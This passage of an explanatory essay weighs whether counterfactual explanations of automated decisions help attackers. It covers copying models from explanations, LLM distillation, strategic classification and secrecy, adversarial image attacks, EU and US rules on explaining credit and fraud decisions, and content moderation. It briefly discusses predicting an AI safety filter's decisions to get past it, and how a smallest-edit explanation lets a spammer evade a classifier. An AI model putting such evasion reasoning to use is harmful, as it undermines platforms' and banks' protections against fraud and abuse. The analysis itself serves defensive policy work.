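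The shape of the boundary matters too. Many neural networks have boundaries made of flat pieces. For these, Dissanayake and Dutta divide the input space into a grid so fine that the boundary is flat inside each cell. One counterfactual in every cell that the boundary crosses then gives a complete copy, and the chance of getting them all from n random queries is at least:

1 − k · (1 − v)ⁿ

The boundary crosses k cells, and v is the share of inputs whose closest counterfactual falls in the cell that receives the fewest. If the closest counterfactuals are spread equally across ten cells, 51 queries guarantee at least a 95% chance of a complete copy. With 1,000 cells, the same guarantee takes about 9,900 queries. Neither formula measures how much explanations reveal beyond the decisions alone, because complicated boundaries also make a model harder to copy from its decisions.

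### What is known about language models

These results mostly concern small models and assume that an outside program calculates the counterfactuals. A language model's boundary is much more complicated. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 words, most of them nonsense. Text also has no obvious equivalent of the straight lines and boxes that make exact copying possible.

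A self-explanation can also help an applicant evade the model but prevent an attacker from copying it exactly. Suppose the lender's model wrote its own explanation and told the applicant at (1, 1) that it would have approved (1.5, 1.5). This explanation is valid because (1.5, 1.5) scores 10.5, and an applicant who lied about both figures would get the loan. But an attacker who assumed that (1.5, 1.5) was the closest counterfactual would conclude that the two features have equal weight and that the rule is a + b ≥ 3. The copy would wrongly refuse someone with no income and savings of £26,000. Mayne and colleagues found that language models rarely give the smallest edit even when asked for it.

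An attacker can still copy a model approximately when its explanations are inexact, because approximate copying needs only correctly labelled examples. The attacker can submit each proposed edit to the model and use its decision as the label, even if the edit fails to reverse the original decision. Khouna and colleagues found that the older copying methods did better with inexact counterfactuals than with the closest ones, apparently because the inexact ones were more varied. Those counterfactuals came from a search program, though, and a language model that always suggests similar edits might not provide the same variety.

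Direct evidence is scarce. Oksuz and colleagues list 13 studies that use explanations to copy models, but all use tables, images or graphs, not text. The closest evidence comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher. In *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations*, Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) gave students 8 to 512 examples from six text datasets. In their method, half of the examples were counterfactuals of the other half, such as "I hated the movie" for "I loved the movie".

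Students trained on these pairs did better than students trained on the same total number of ordinary examples, especially with 64 or fewer examples. With eight examples of film reviews, the pairs improved one distillation method by more than ten points. The paper's theory for simple models helps explain the improvement. The information in an example is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the teacher's probability for one of the two categories. This is 0.25 at the boundary and 0.0475 when the teacher is 95% sure, so an example at the boundary provides about five times as much information. *COFFEQA* (2026) extends the approach from sorting texts into categories to answering questions about a supplied text.

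These experiments show that counterfactuals can carry useful information about a language model's decision boundary on a narrow task, but not that an outsider could use self-explanations to copy a large commercial model. Hamman and colleagues had access to the teacher's probabilities and, for some methods, its internal values. They wrote the counterfactuals with help from another language model and used the teacher to check them.

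However, an attacker may not need to copy the whole model. To get past a safety filter, they might only need to predict its decisions about one kind of request, which is closer to what the students learned. If the task is narrow enough, they may not need explanations either. For the income task that Mayne and colleagues used, a table of the model's answers to every possible input is already a perfect copy.

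## Whether keeping the decision rule secret protects it

A model's operator can keep its decision rule secret, but outsiders can often work out much of it from the decisions. Whether secrecy is still useful depends on who is trying to get past the rule. If people must spend time or money to change the information the model uses about them, the operator can allow for those changes in advance, and hiding the rule may then make its decisions less accurate. Secrecy is more useful against attackers who can change almost anything for free. An explanation can therefore sometimes improve the operator's own decisions, which bears on premise 5, that the harm of explanations outweighs their benefits.

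### Ciphers and classifiers

In the 19th century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later phrased this as "the enemy knows the system". A design tends to leak because many people have to know it, and it is slow to replace, while a key is short and its owner can change it in moments. Publishing the design also lets outsiders find faults that the designers missed.

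Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, take a similar view of decisions about people. Lenders often keep their scoring rules secret for fear of gaming, but "secrecy is not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from the outcomes. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, mention a German campaign that tried to reverse-engineer the credit bureau SCHUFA's secret score by asking the public to donate data.

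The best argument for secrecy is that a learned classifier, unlike a cipher, has no short key to change after a leak, because the whole rule is the secret. A bank can retrain its fraud model, but a new model trained on the same payments will probably have many of the same weaknesses. Attackers of image classifiers already rely on such shared weaknesses when they alter a picture to fool their own model and then use it against somebody else's.

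The owner can't remove all the weaknesses either. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested 66 image classifiers with built-in defences against small alterations in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. On a standard collection of small photographs, the classifiers got about 12% of the pictures wrong on average, and 29% under the strongest attack, which never queried them. Nobody would use a cipher that failed this often, but a bank has to check for fraud even if its model is imperfect. If a system will fail against anyone who knows it well, secrecy is one of the few protections left.

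Kerckhoffs's principle is a good test, and most classifiers fail it. That is a reason not to rely on secrecy, but a classifier's owner wouldn't necessarily gain by giving it up. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy may prove necessary in some cases.

### A public rule that allows for gaming

Hardt and colleagues describe a school that wants to admit children based on the number of books in their homes, because that number predicts success at school. Parents who hear about this can buy an attic full of unread books.

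Their model of the problem, strategic classification, is a game with two moves. The operator first publishes a rule f, which gives 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. Each person then changes their features from x to the y that leaves them best off after the cost of the change, c(x, y):

Δ(x) = arg max over y of: f(y) − c(x, y)

Δ(x) is the person's best response. Being accepted instead of rejected is worth 2 (from −1 to 1), so a rejected person finds the lowest-cost y that the operator would accept and moves there if the cost is below 2. That y is a minimal counterfactual if the distance measure matches the person's costs. Vorobeychik notes in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* that strategic classification has essentially the same mathematical core as counterfactual explanations and adversarial attacks.

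The operator anticipates the best response and chooses the rule that maximises:

Pr[h(x) = f(Δ(x))]

Here h(x) is the correct decision for the person's original features. In this model, changing those features is therefore always gaming and never makes the person more deserving of acceptance.

Suppose a lender judges applicants only by their bank balance on the day they apply. Applicants with at least £10,000 of their own will repay, and the others won't. Anyone can raise their balance by borrowing from friends for the day, but larger amounts are more trouble to borrow, and nobody would borrow more than £2,000 to get the loan. The lender has 1,000 applicants, whose savings are spread evenly between £0 and £20,000, so there are 50 applicants in each £1,000 range.

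If the lender publishes a threshold of £10,000, everyone with £8,000 or more gets a loan. The lender then makes 100 bad loans and judges 90% of applicants correctly. If it publishes a threshold of £12,000 instead, applicants with £10,000 can just reach it and those with less can't, so every decision is correct. (This example assumes that applicants who would just break even do top up, whereas Hardt and colleagues assume that they don't.)

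But the higher threshold means that the 100 deserving applicants with between £10,000 and £12,000 now have to borrow an average of £1,000 each to get their loans. Researchers call the average cost to all deserving people the social burden. Here it is equivalent to each of the 500 deserving applicants borrowing £200.

With many features, finding the best rule is harder. Hardt and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm can get close to it when the cost of a change is separable:

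c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

Books are an example, since going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. For costs in general, even approximating the best rule well is computationally intractable. In a test on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, the method used a rough estimate of what each change would cost a spammer. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming and the estimate was wrong.

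### What secrecy can cost the operator

A lender might reasonably set the threshold at £12,000 and also keep it secret, to be on the safe side. Ghalme and colleagues studied this combination. In their model, the operator uses a rule designed for people who know it, but hides it, and applicants form a guess g from decisions about other people. The price of opacity is the resulting increase in the error rate:

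POP = err(f, g) − err(f, f)

If the decision rule's error rate is higher when people respond to their guess at the rule than when they respond to the true rule, the operator would do better to publish it.

In the lending example, the price depends on both the threshold and the guess:

| Threshold | What applicants believe | Bad loans | Deserving applicants refused | Price of opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
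| £12,000 | £12,000 (published) | 0 | 0 | – |
| £12,000 | £11,000 | 0 | 100 | 10 points |
| £12,000 | £13,000 | 0 | 50 | 5 points |
| £10,000 | £10,000 (published) | 100 | 0 | – |
| £10,000 | £11,000 | 50 | 0 | −5 points |

A tiny error in applicants' guess at the threshold can cause a large error in the lender's decisions. When the threshold is £12,000 and applicants guess £11,000, deserving applicants either top up to £11,000 or think they already have enough, and the lender refuses them. A guess of £11,999 would do just as much damage, because applicants top up only as far as they think they must.

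In the last row, secrecy helps the lender because a threshold of £10,000 makes no allowance for gaming, so the lender gains when some applicants fail to game it. Raising the threshold and hiding it both defend against gaming, and a lender that does both refuses people it should accept.

Ghalme and colleagues proved that the price is positive whenever:

Pr(x is in E) > 2 · err(f, f)

E is the set of people whose result depends on whether the rule is public. They also proved that everyone in E would be accepted under the public rule and rejected under the secret one. Rejecting someone in E corrects a mistake only if that person didn't deserve acceptance, and there can't be more such people than mistakes the public rule would make. If E has more than twice as many people as the public rule would make mistakes, most of the people in E must be deserving.

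They then simulated the effect on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American platform where people lend to each other. When applicants had few past decisions to learn from, they guessed the rule badly, and secrecy reduced the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points. With 4,096 decisions each, the reduction was still about 4 points. One simulated applicant would have got a loan with her true details, but nearly all her contacts on the platform had been refused, so she formed a wrong idea of the rule, changed her details and was refused. Applicants with few contacts generally did worse. The simulation counts a decision as correct if it matches Prosper's own risk grade, and the applicants' behaviour comes from the model, so the figures don't show what a real lender would lose.

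The operator loses because it doesn't know what applicants believe about the rule. If it could predict their guesses, it could design the rule around them, but Ghalme and colleagues consider that case less realistic.

*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies an operator that updates its rule as it learns from its mistakes. Applicants know only the past rules, as students may know a university's earlier cut-off scores. They respond to a weighted average of these rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one that followed it. Keeping the current rule secret can multiply the operator's mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9, compared with publishing each rule. In other cases the multiplier is k, the largest number of different starting points from which people could make themselves look identical.

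The first multiplier arises because people respond to out-of-date rules. If the lender quietly raised its threshold from £10,000 to £12,000, deserving applicants with £10,500 would keep applying without a top-up, and the lender would keep refusing them until the new rule outweighed the old one in their memories. The second arises because the operator gets worse data. Someone who knows the rule and can't meet it has no reason to change anything, so a rejected application shows their true features. If the rule is secret, people may change their features and still be rejected, and the operator can't tell what their original features were.

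These worst-case results assume that some available rule would make no mistakes if everyone responded to it, that the operator doesn't randomise, and that applicants arrive in the worst possible order. They show that withholding a rule can backfire badly, but not how often it does.

Both papers' arguments for openness depend on there being deserving people who try to meet the rule and fail. Many loan applicants do this, but probably few cardholders do, because they don't normally plan their shopping around the bank's fraud model. So the arguments are much weaker for card payments.

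### Revealing part of the rule

The lender could also announce that the threshold is somewhere between £10,000 and £12,000. Cautious applicants, who top up only if they can be sure of success, will act as if it were £12,000. Those with less than £10,000 can't reach £12,000, so they don't try. Every decision is then correct, whether the real threshold is £10,000 or £12,000. Publishing £12,000 would give the lender the same accuracy and put the same burden on deserving applicants.

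Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, proved a general version of this. In their model, the operator announces a set of possible rules that must include the real one, and people plan for the worst case. If the rules differ only in their threshold, the announcement has the same effect as making changes more expensive. With straight-line distance, people's reach past the true threshold becomes:

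effective reach = original reach − (highest announced threshold − true threshold)

If the lender's true threshold is £10,000, this is £2,000 − £2,000 = £0. Hiding only the threshold can reduce gaming, but it can't achieve higher accuracy than the best public rule.

The result changes if applicants are willing to gamble. Suppose they think the threshold is equally likely to be £10,000 or £12,000, and would add up to £1,000 to their balance for a 50% chance of a loan. Someone with £9,500 will then raise their balance to £10,000. If the threshold is £10,000, the lender now makes 50 bad loans.

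Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, assume this sort of applicant. Everyone starts with the same beliefs about how likely each rule is, and makes the change with the best expected result. The operator's rule is fixed, but it can truthfully rule out some of the alternatives. Suppose the lender's threshold is £11,000 and applicants think that any figure from £8,000 to £14,000 is equally likely:

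- If the lender reveals nothing, each extra £1,000 raises the chance of approval by only a sixth, which isn't worth the trouble. Nobody tops up, and the lender refuses 50 deserving applicants.
- If it reveals the threshold, everyone with £9,000 or more gets a loan, including 50 people who won't repay.
- If it says that the threshold is between £10,500 and £12,000, topping up to £12,000 is worthwhile for everyone with at least £10,000 and for nobody else. Every decision is correct.

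Partial disclosure works best here because the announcement encourages only people who deserve a loan. The lender could do equally well by adopting and publishing a threshold of £12,000, so partial disclosure matters most to an operator that can't easily change its rule. Finding the best announcement is computationally intractable in general, even for simple thresholds, but Cohen and colleagues give an efficient method for cases where applicants consider all the listed rules equally likely.

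In one of the paper's examples, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and only people with at least 1.9 are qualified. The best public threshold is 2, but people can raise their score by up to 1, so the decisions are right only 55% of the time. If applicants instead think there is a 90% chance that the threshold is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2, accuracy rises to 100%, because no unqualified person finds it worthwhile to reach 2. The operator has told applicants nothing they didn't already believe, but this accuracy depends on their being wrong about the threshold. An honest explanation to one rejected applicant with a score of 1.8 could start to correct that mistake and lower the accuracy.

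Cohen and colleagues also have a result for threshold rules at least as strict as the correct one, and it doesn't depend on particular beliefs. Publishing such a rule minimises the number of deserving people rejected. Revealing nothing never lets in more undeserving people than publishing does, but revealing part of the rule may let in even fewer. An operator's best policy depends on which mistake it minds more. For example, a lender that loses good customers has a reason to publish its rule, while a bank that mainly wants to stop stolen cards has a reason to reveal little.

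Announcing several quite different possible rules can achieve more than hiding a threshold. In Hikri and Rosenfeld's example, a firm tells candidates that its coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, but doesn't tell them which. Candidates who are good at only one would have to prepare for both, and some will find that too much work. Those who are already good at both won't need the extra preparation.

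In an artificial dataset designed to show the effect, a rule that ignored gaming was right 62.9% of the time, and the best public rule the standard method found was right 88.4% of the time. Announcing two possible rules raised accuracy to 94.5%, and announcing three raised it to 99.2%. The real rule was a simple weighted sum in every case. The improvement came from how people responded, since they changed their features only if they could satisfy every announced rule.

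Hikri and Rosenfeld also used real data on employment, again with simulated behaviour. Accuracy rose as they allowed more uncertainty about the weights, then levelled off before the limit. But when they trained a rule assuming it would be public and made it vague afterwards, accuracy fell quickly to 50%, no better than chance on this data. An operator that wants to hide part of its rule should therefore design the rule with that in mind. All these gains assume that people plan for the worst, and a thief with many stolen cards has little reason to do so.

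### What one disclosed fact is worth

Fenaux and colleagues studied what an attacker gains from learning whether a model has a defence against altered images. They tested nine attacks and 181 models on two photo collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The attacker alters a picture until it fools a substitute model, without querying the target, and then submits it to the target once.

An attack works better if the substitute model matches the target. On CIFAR-10, attacks raised the error rate of defended models by an average of 8.1 percentage points when built on defended substitutes, compared with 2.5 points when built on undefended ones. Fenaux and colleagues describe the matching attack as up to 3.2 times as effective.

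Hiding this fact helps less than that result suggests. They also compared two games, one in which the attacker and defender choose at the same time and one in which the attacker learns the defender's choice first. Knowing the choice gained the attacker an average of only 0.46 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on ImageNet. These averages leave out the attacks that gained nothing, and with all nine attacks included they fall to about 0.25 and 0.22 points.

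Both results are right because they come from different comparisons. The 3.2 comes from comparing a correct guess with a wrong one. The game's result comes from comparing knowing the answer with making the best possible guess, which is usually correct. The table shows why, giving the share of ImageNet pictures that the target gets wrong under VNI-FGSM, one of the strongest attacks.

| Attacker's substitute | Undefended target | Defended target |
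|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Defended | 34.8% | 36.4% |

A defender who left the model undefended would risk an error rate of 58.2%, so most will defend it. Attackers can work this out, so they use a defended substitute. The defender's best secret strategy is to leave the model undefended 21.5% of the time, for an expected error rate of 36.1%. A defender who always defends, and says so, has an error rate of 36.4%. Secrecy therefore lowers the error rate by about 0.3 percentage points, and only if the defender actually leaves the model undefended about a fifth of the time. On CIFAR-10, the best strategy against this attack is to always defend, so secrecy doesn't help.

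If attackers can also choose the best of the nine attacks, disclosure costs the defender 0.18 points on ImageNet and nothing on CIFAR-10.

Like marginal leakage, the game measures only what disclosure adds, so disclosing a fact that attackers would guess anyway makes little difference. A thief will probably suspect that a high price counts against a payment, so confirming it helps the thief little. But the game's small figures are for disclosing whether a model has a defence, which is a yes-or-no question with an obvious likely answer. They don't apply to a minimal counterfactual, which would reveal that the limit is £499, a figure few thieves would guess.

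### Attackers who pay almost nothing

Strategic classification works because people's features are hard to change. The lender's threshold of £12,000 keeps out people with less than £10,000 because they can't or won't borrow more than £2,000. Suppose some applicants can edit a bank statement to show any balance up to £20,000. To keep out a forger with no savings, the lender would need a threshold just above £20,000. Only honest applicants with more than about £18,000 could borrow enough to reach it, so the lender would refuse about 400 of the 500 deserving applicants. A smaller increase wouldn't keep the forger out, because he could type a larger number, but honest applicants would still have to find more money.

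In the spam experiment, Hardt and colleagues penalized each change an attacker could make according to how much it would hinder the spammer's purpose. Removing a link to malware makes the message useless to the spammer, so a rule that depends on the link can be public, at least in principle. Spammers lose very little by rewording the rest of the message, so a rule that depends on the wording can't be made safe by making it stricter.

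The thief who buys a console for £499 instead of £640 gives up only some of the value of the goods, and someone who rewords a prompt to a chatbot may give up nothing. Against these attackers, the operator can't set a requirement that only deserving people will find worth meeting. Secrecy still makes them use up attempts finding out what works, which matters most if failed attempts have serious consequences for them.

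## Explaining credit and fraud decisions

A bank can usually explain a refused loan without helping anyone cheat, because the best advice it can give is how to become a better borrower. Explaining a blocked payment is riskier because a thief could learn what would have gone through. A cardholder whose payment was wrongly blocked needs a way to prove who they are. EU and US law broadly reflect this difference by requiring explanations of credit decisions and letting banks say much less about fraud decisions.

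### The right to an explanation of a credit score

In the leading European case, a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month. It did so because the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. According to the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the scoring company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. It also sent her a score suggesting that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

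The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain its logic, and the company replied that this was a trade secret. In 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. But the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already told CK enough. CK challenged this decision in a Viennese court, which asked the EU's Court of Justice what a proper explanation must contain.

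An expert appointed by the Viennese court had proposed giving CK her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the exact ranges of data that receive the same value. So that she could check this information, the company would also give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers. The formula and the ranges together would have revealed the whole decision boundary.

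The Court of Justice held that when a wholly automated decision significantly affects someone, that person has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. They must be able to understand which of their data the company used, however complicated the system is. A formula or a description of every step wouldn't satisfy this duty, because most people couldn't follow it. The company doesn't necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm.

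The Court also cautiously approved of counterfactual explanations. It said the Viennese court could find it sufficient to tell CK the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. The Court did not require a counterfactual, and it did not say in this passage that one must be minimal.

The words "actually applied" mean that a language model's plausible account of why it refused someone wouldn't meet the standard if the decision depended on something else. The Court held that if the profiling behind the refusal differed from the result that CK received, the company must explain the difference.

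The right is mainly meant to let people give their view of a decision and contest it, and that doesn't always require telling them how to improve. Suppose CK had learned that she would have got the contract if she had been ten years older. She couldn't have acted on that, and a fraudster would have gained little from it, but she would have had good grounds for a complaint.

Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would compromise a trade secret, but the Court of Justice ruled that a country can't settle the matter in advance. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the customer may see. Palazzo (2025), in *The Right to Explanation of Automated Decisions under the GDPR*, warns that this weighing could make companies less accountable and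 argues that trade secrets should justify a refusal to explain only in exceptional cases.

A bank could make the same claim about its fraud thresholds. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is commercially valuable because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. A £499 limit might well qualify. But the judgment concerned a credit score, and it doesn't settle whether blocking a single purchase affects a customer enough for the right to apply.

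### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders have a more specific duty. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency that writes the detailed rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2022) quotes the Act as accepting a statement of reasons "only if it contains the specific reasons for the adverse action taken". Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either give the principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Citing internal policy or saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough.

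The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the lender's stated reasons to accurately describe the factors it scored. The lender must name every factor that was a principal reason, even if its link to loan repayment is unclear, as with the age of the applicant's car. But it doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant has lived at the address too briefly.

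The duty therefore produces a list of important features, which is much less than a counterfactual. The list also depends on how the lender compiles it. The CFPB accepts several methods, including comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Here is a made-up scorecard with a pass mark of 200:

| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
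|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 60 | 70 | 95 |
| Length of residence | 20 | 45 | 50 |
| Existing debts | 90 | 85 | 105 |
| Total | 170 | 200 | 250 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant falls furthest short on length of residence, by 25 points. Compared with all applicants, they fall furthest short on income, by 35 points. Either answer would be truthful, but both would leave out that the applicant needed 30 more points. If they stayed at the same address until they had 45 points for residence, their total would be 195 and the lender would refuse them again.

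A counterfactual would be more useful to this applicant, but it might not satisfy US law on its own. For example, "You would have got the loan with a higher income" leaves out length of residence, which the lender has to mention if it was also a principal reason. An American lender that wants to offer counterfactuals should give them alongside the list of reasons.

The duty still applies after two recent changes in policy. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists dozens of documents that the agency withdrew in May 2025, including its 2022 circular on credit decisions based on complex algorithms and a later one on its sample forms for giving reasons. In that guidance, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the agency had said that lenders can't excuse noncompliance by saying their technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. Even without the guidance, neither the Act nor the regulation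 exempts complicated models.

The agency then amended the regulation itself, effective 21 July 2026 (CFPB, 2026). The legal blog Financial Services Perspectives (2026) lists the three subjects of the amendments, which don't include the duty to give reasons: liability for policies that unintentionally disadvantage a group, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes for particular groups.

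### Where the law treats fraud differently

The same US regulation requires a bank to give reasons when it refuses a loan application, but usually not when it blocks a card payment. The duty applies only to "adverse action", and the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2* excludes most refusals at the point of sale from that term. Its examples include an expired card, a purchase above the credit limit, and circumstances that suggest fraud, such as heavy use of a card in a short time.

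The exclusion has limits. A bank that closes a customer's credit card account, rather than blocking one payment, usually has to give reasons, because the CFPB counts most terminations of individual accounts as adverse action. No exclusion specifically covers a loan application refused on suspicion of fraud, so an identity thief who applies in someone else's name may receive the lender's reasons. This risk is a good argument for the rule that lets lenders name a factor without saying how much it would have to change.

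The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. Under *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, people have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the "high-risk" systems listed in an annex to the Act, when a decision based on a system's output significantly affects someone. It can therefore apply when an employee makes the final decision, whereas the GDPR right in CK's case concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

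The annex covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness but excludes those used to detect financial fraud, according to a presentation by the Bank of Finland. The European Commission's draft guidelines, as described by the law firm DLA Piper (2026), limit this exclusion to systems whose main purpose is detecting fraud, so a bank can't avoid the credit rules by adding a fraud check to its scoring model. Checks for money laundering don't count as fraud detection, but they often fall outside the credit category anyway because they don't assess creditworthiness.

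The high-risk rules for credit scoring won't apply until 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight as reasons for the postponement. When the right to an explanation begins is open to argument, because Article 86 is in the chapter on monitoring and enforcement, not the one on high-risk systems. Meanwhile, people refused credit by a wholly automated decision can rely on the GDPR.

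US law requires secrecy, rather than merely permitting it, when a bank reports a customer to the authorities. Under *§ 1020.320 Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, in the eCFR, the US government's online copy of federal regulations, banks must report certain suspicious transactions that involve at least $5,000. Nobody at the bank may disclose a report, or any information that would reveal that one exists, except to the authorities and in a few other cases. *SAR Confidentiality Reminder for Internal and External Counsel of Financial Institutions* (2012), from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives the reports, warns that disclosure could tip off suspects, discourage banks from reporting and endanger the people who report. In 2012, the penalties for unauthorised disclosure included up to five years in prison.

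A customer may ask the bank's chatbot whether the bank has reported them. The chatbot can't say yes, even when that is true. It also can't safely say no to customers who haven't been reported, because refusing to answer the others would then reveal that they had been. FinCEN therefore extends the duty of secrecy to information revealing that no report exists. The chatbot can comply without lying by telling every customer that the bank never discusses such reports.

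The eCFR text doesn't prohibit a bank from disclosing the underlying facts and transactions, provided that nobody involved learns of the report. A bank could therefore tell a customer that it stopped a transfer because the amount was unusual for the account, if this didn't give the report away. A purchase the size of the £640 console would also be well below the $5,000 threshold unless it were part of something larger. The rule on reports therefore doesn't stop a bank from explaining most blocked card payments.

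The $5,000 threshold is public, but knowing it helps criminals less than knowing the £499 limit would. The rule applies to transactions that "aggregate" to $5,000, so splitting $9,000 into two transfers of $4,500 doesn't avoid it. A transaction designed to evade the reporting rules is also a reason for a report. A fraud model based only on the price of each purchase would have neither protection.

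### How the premises apply to credit

Premise 3, that the change can leave the attacker's purpose intact, fails when the applicant makes a real improvement, such as paying off debts. It holds for applicants who lie or game the model, but a lender can often ask for proof of income or check debts with a credit bureau. The risk is therefore greatest for features that are easy to change or fake and hard to verify. A lender that must disclose every principal reason will sometimes reveal one of these features, and should then consider removing it from the model.

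Premise 4 is stronger than it might seem, because an attacker who sees only the decisions can't test loan applications as quickly as card payments. If a lender took the full 30 days to answer each application, a search of ten applications would take 300 days, and repeated applications can hurt the applicant's credit score. An exact counterfactual would remove the need to search, and for a simple scoring model it might reveal the whole rule. The shorter US list of reasons leaves the applicant to work out how much each factor has to change.

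The argument against explaining credit decisions is weakest at premise 5, that the harm outweighs the benefits. An explanation can show an honest applicant how to qualify, or reveal that the lender used the wrong data. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that without explanations people can't challenge unfair, discriminatory or mistaken decisions. The lender also usually has time to verify an application before paying out. Some applicants will still cheat, but that is a better reason to improve checks and give less exact counterfactuals than to withhold explanations.

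### How the premises apply to fraud

Whether premise 3 holds for blocked payments depends on which counterfactual the bank gives. "This payment would have gone through at £499" is as useful to a thief as to the cardholder. "This payment would have gone through if you had confirmed it in your banking app" may be just as true, but a thief who has only the card number can't act on it. The second explanation is also better for the cardholder, who wanted the £640 console, not a cheaper one.

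This solution doesn't always work. A cardholder may have lost their phone, or a thief may have taken over the app as well as the card. In some scams, the fraudster persuades the real account holder to send the money, so proof of identity doesn't show that the payment is safe. The bank may help more by telling the customer why the payment looks like a scam, although a fraudster who is coaching the customer may hear the explanation too.

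Premise 4 holds most clearly for a thief with one card, and less clearly for a gang that can test thousands. Stripe's generic decline messages indicate that payment companies take the danger seriously, but they don't show how often thieves have exploited a more detailed message.

For premise 5, the cost to thieves' victims has to be weighed against the benefit to wrongly blocked customers. Revealing the threshold is worthwhile only if:

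(1 − q) · b > q · Δ · L

Here q is the share of blocked payments that are fraudulent, and b is the value of the explanation to an honest customer. Δ is the marginal leakage, in this case the increase in a thief's chance of success, and L is the loss from a successful fraud.

Suppose that 30% of blocked payments are fraudulent, and that revealing the £499 limit raises a thief's chance of success from 20% to 60%. Revealing it then adds an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.4 × £499, or about £60 for each blocked payment. To justify that loss, the explanation would have to be worth about £86 to each honest customer. If only 5% of blocked payments were fraudulent, it would have to be worth only about £10.50. These figures are invented, but they show that a bank has a much stronger reason to explain blocked payments when few of them are fraudulent.

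However, b should measure what the threshold adds to the best safe explanation, rather than to no explanation. A cardholder who can confirm the payment in the app gets the console with or without knowing the £499 limit, so learning it is worth very little to them. All three premises then hold for an explanation that reveals the limit, at least against a thief with only a few tries, but they don't justify refusing to tell the cardholder that the bank suspected fraud and how to get the payment approved.

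A customer whose purchases the model keeps blocking has a stronger claim to a fuller explanation, because confirming every purchase is a burden and the model may be treating some group unfairly. The bank could show its thresholds to a regulator or court instead of the customer. The Court of Justice requires this when a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret.

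## Explaining content moderation decisions

When a platform removes a post, it can tell the author which rule the post broke, which passage broke it, or the smallest edit that would have kept it up. The rule and the passage usually give honest authors what they need, while the smallest edit mostly helps people who want to get round the filter. EU law requires platforms to give reasons for most removals, but not the smallest edit, and it lets them give commercial spammers no reasons. There is some evidence that explanations improve behaviour, although people who want to break the rules also learn from unexplained blocks.

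### The rule, the passage and the smallest edit

Suppose a gardening forum bans advertising. A member writes that a copper spray cured their tomatoes of blight, links to the shop that sells it, and adds that the code TOM20 takes 20% off. A classifier removes the post. The member may be a gardener who found the code on the packet, or a spammer who earns a commission on each sale and posts the same message on hundreds of forums.

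| Explanation | What the gardener learns | What the spammer learns |
|---|---|---|
| "We don't allow advertising" | Why the post disappeared, and what to avoid next time | Almost nothing, because the spammer knew it was an advert |
| "The discount code is advertising" | Which part to delete or defend | The filter reacted to the code, and perhaps not to the link |
| "The post would have stayed up without the code" | One version that the filter allows | A version that the filter allows and that still links to the shop |

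The spammer can now post the link everywhere and put the code on the shop's own page. The new posts are still adverts, so premise 3 (that the change can leave the attacker's purpose intact) holds for this edit. It would fail if the smallest edit deleted everything about the shop.

The smallest edit isn't very good advice for the gardener either. A post with only the link may still break the forum's written rule, so a human moderator could remove the second version too. The classifier enforces that rule imperfectly, and the smallest edit reflects what the classifier actually does, including its mistakes. Publishing the rule doesn't reveal those mistakes, and an author who follows the rule will usually be safe.

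But the rule alone is often too vague. Blackwell (2025) notes in *Content Moderation Futures* that people often first encounter a platform's rules by breaking one, often by accident, and that rules may use specialised terms. Someone who learns only that a 900-word post was "harassment" may not know which sentence broke the rule. Identifying the passage solves this, but it can weaken security. In the hotel-review experiment by Arora and colleagues, highlighted words helped people fool a simple model.

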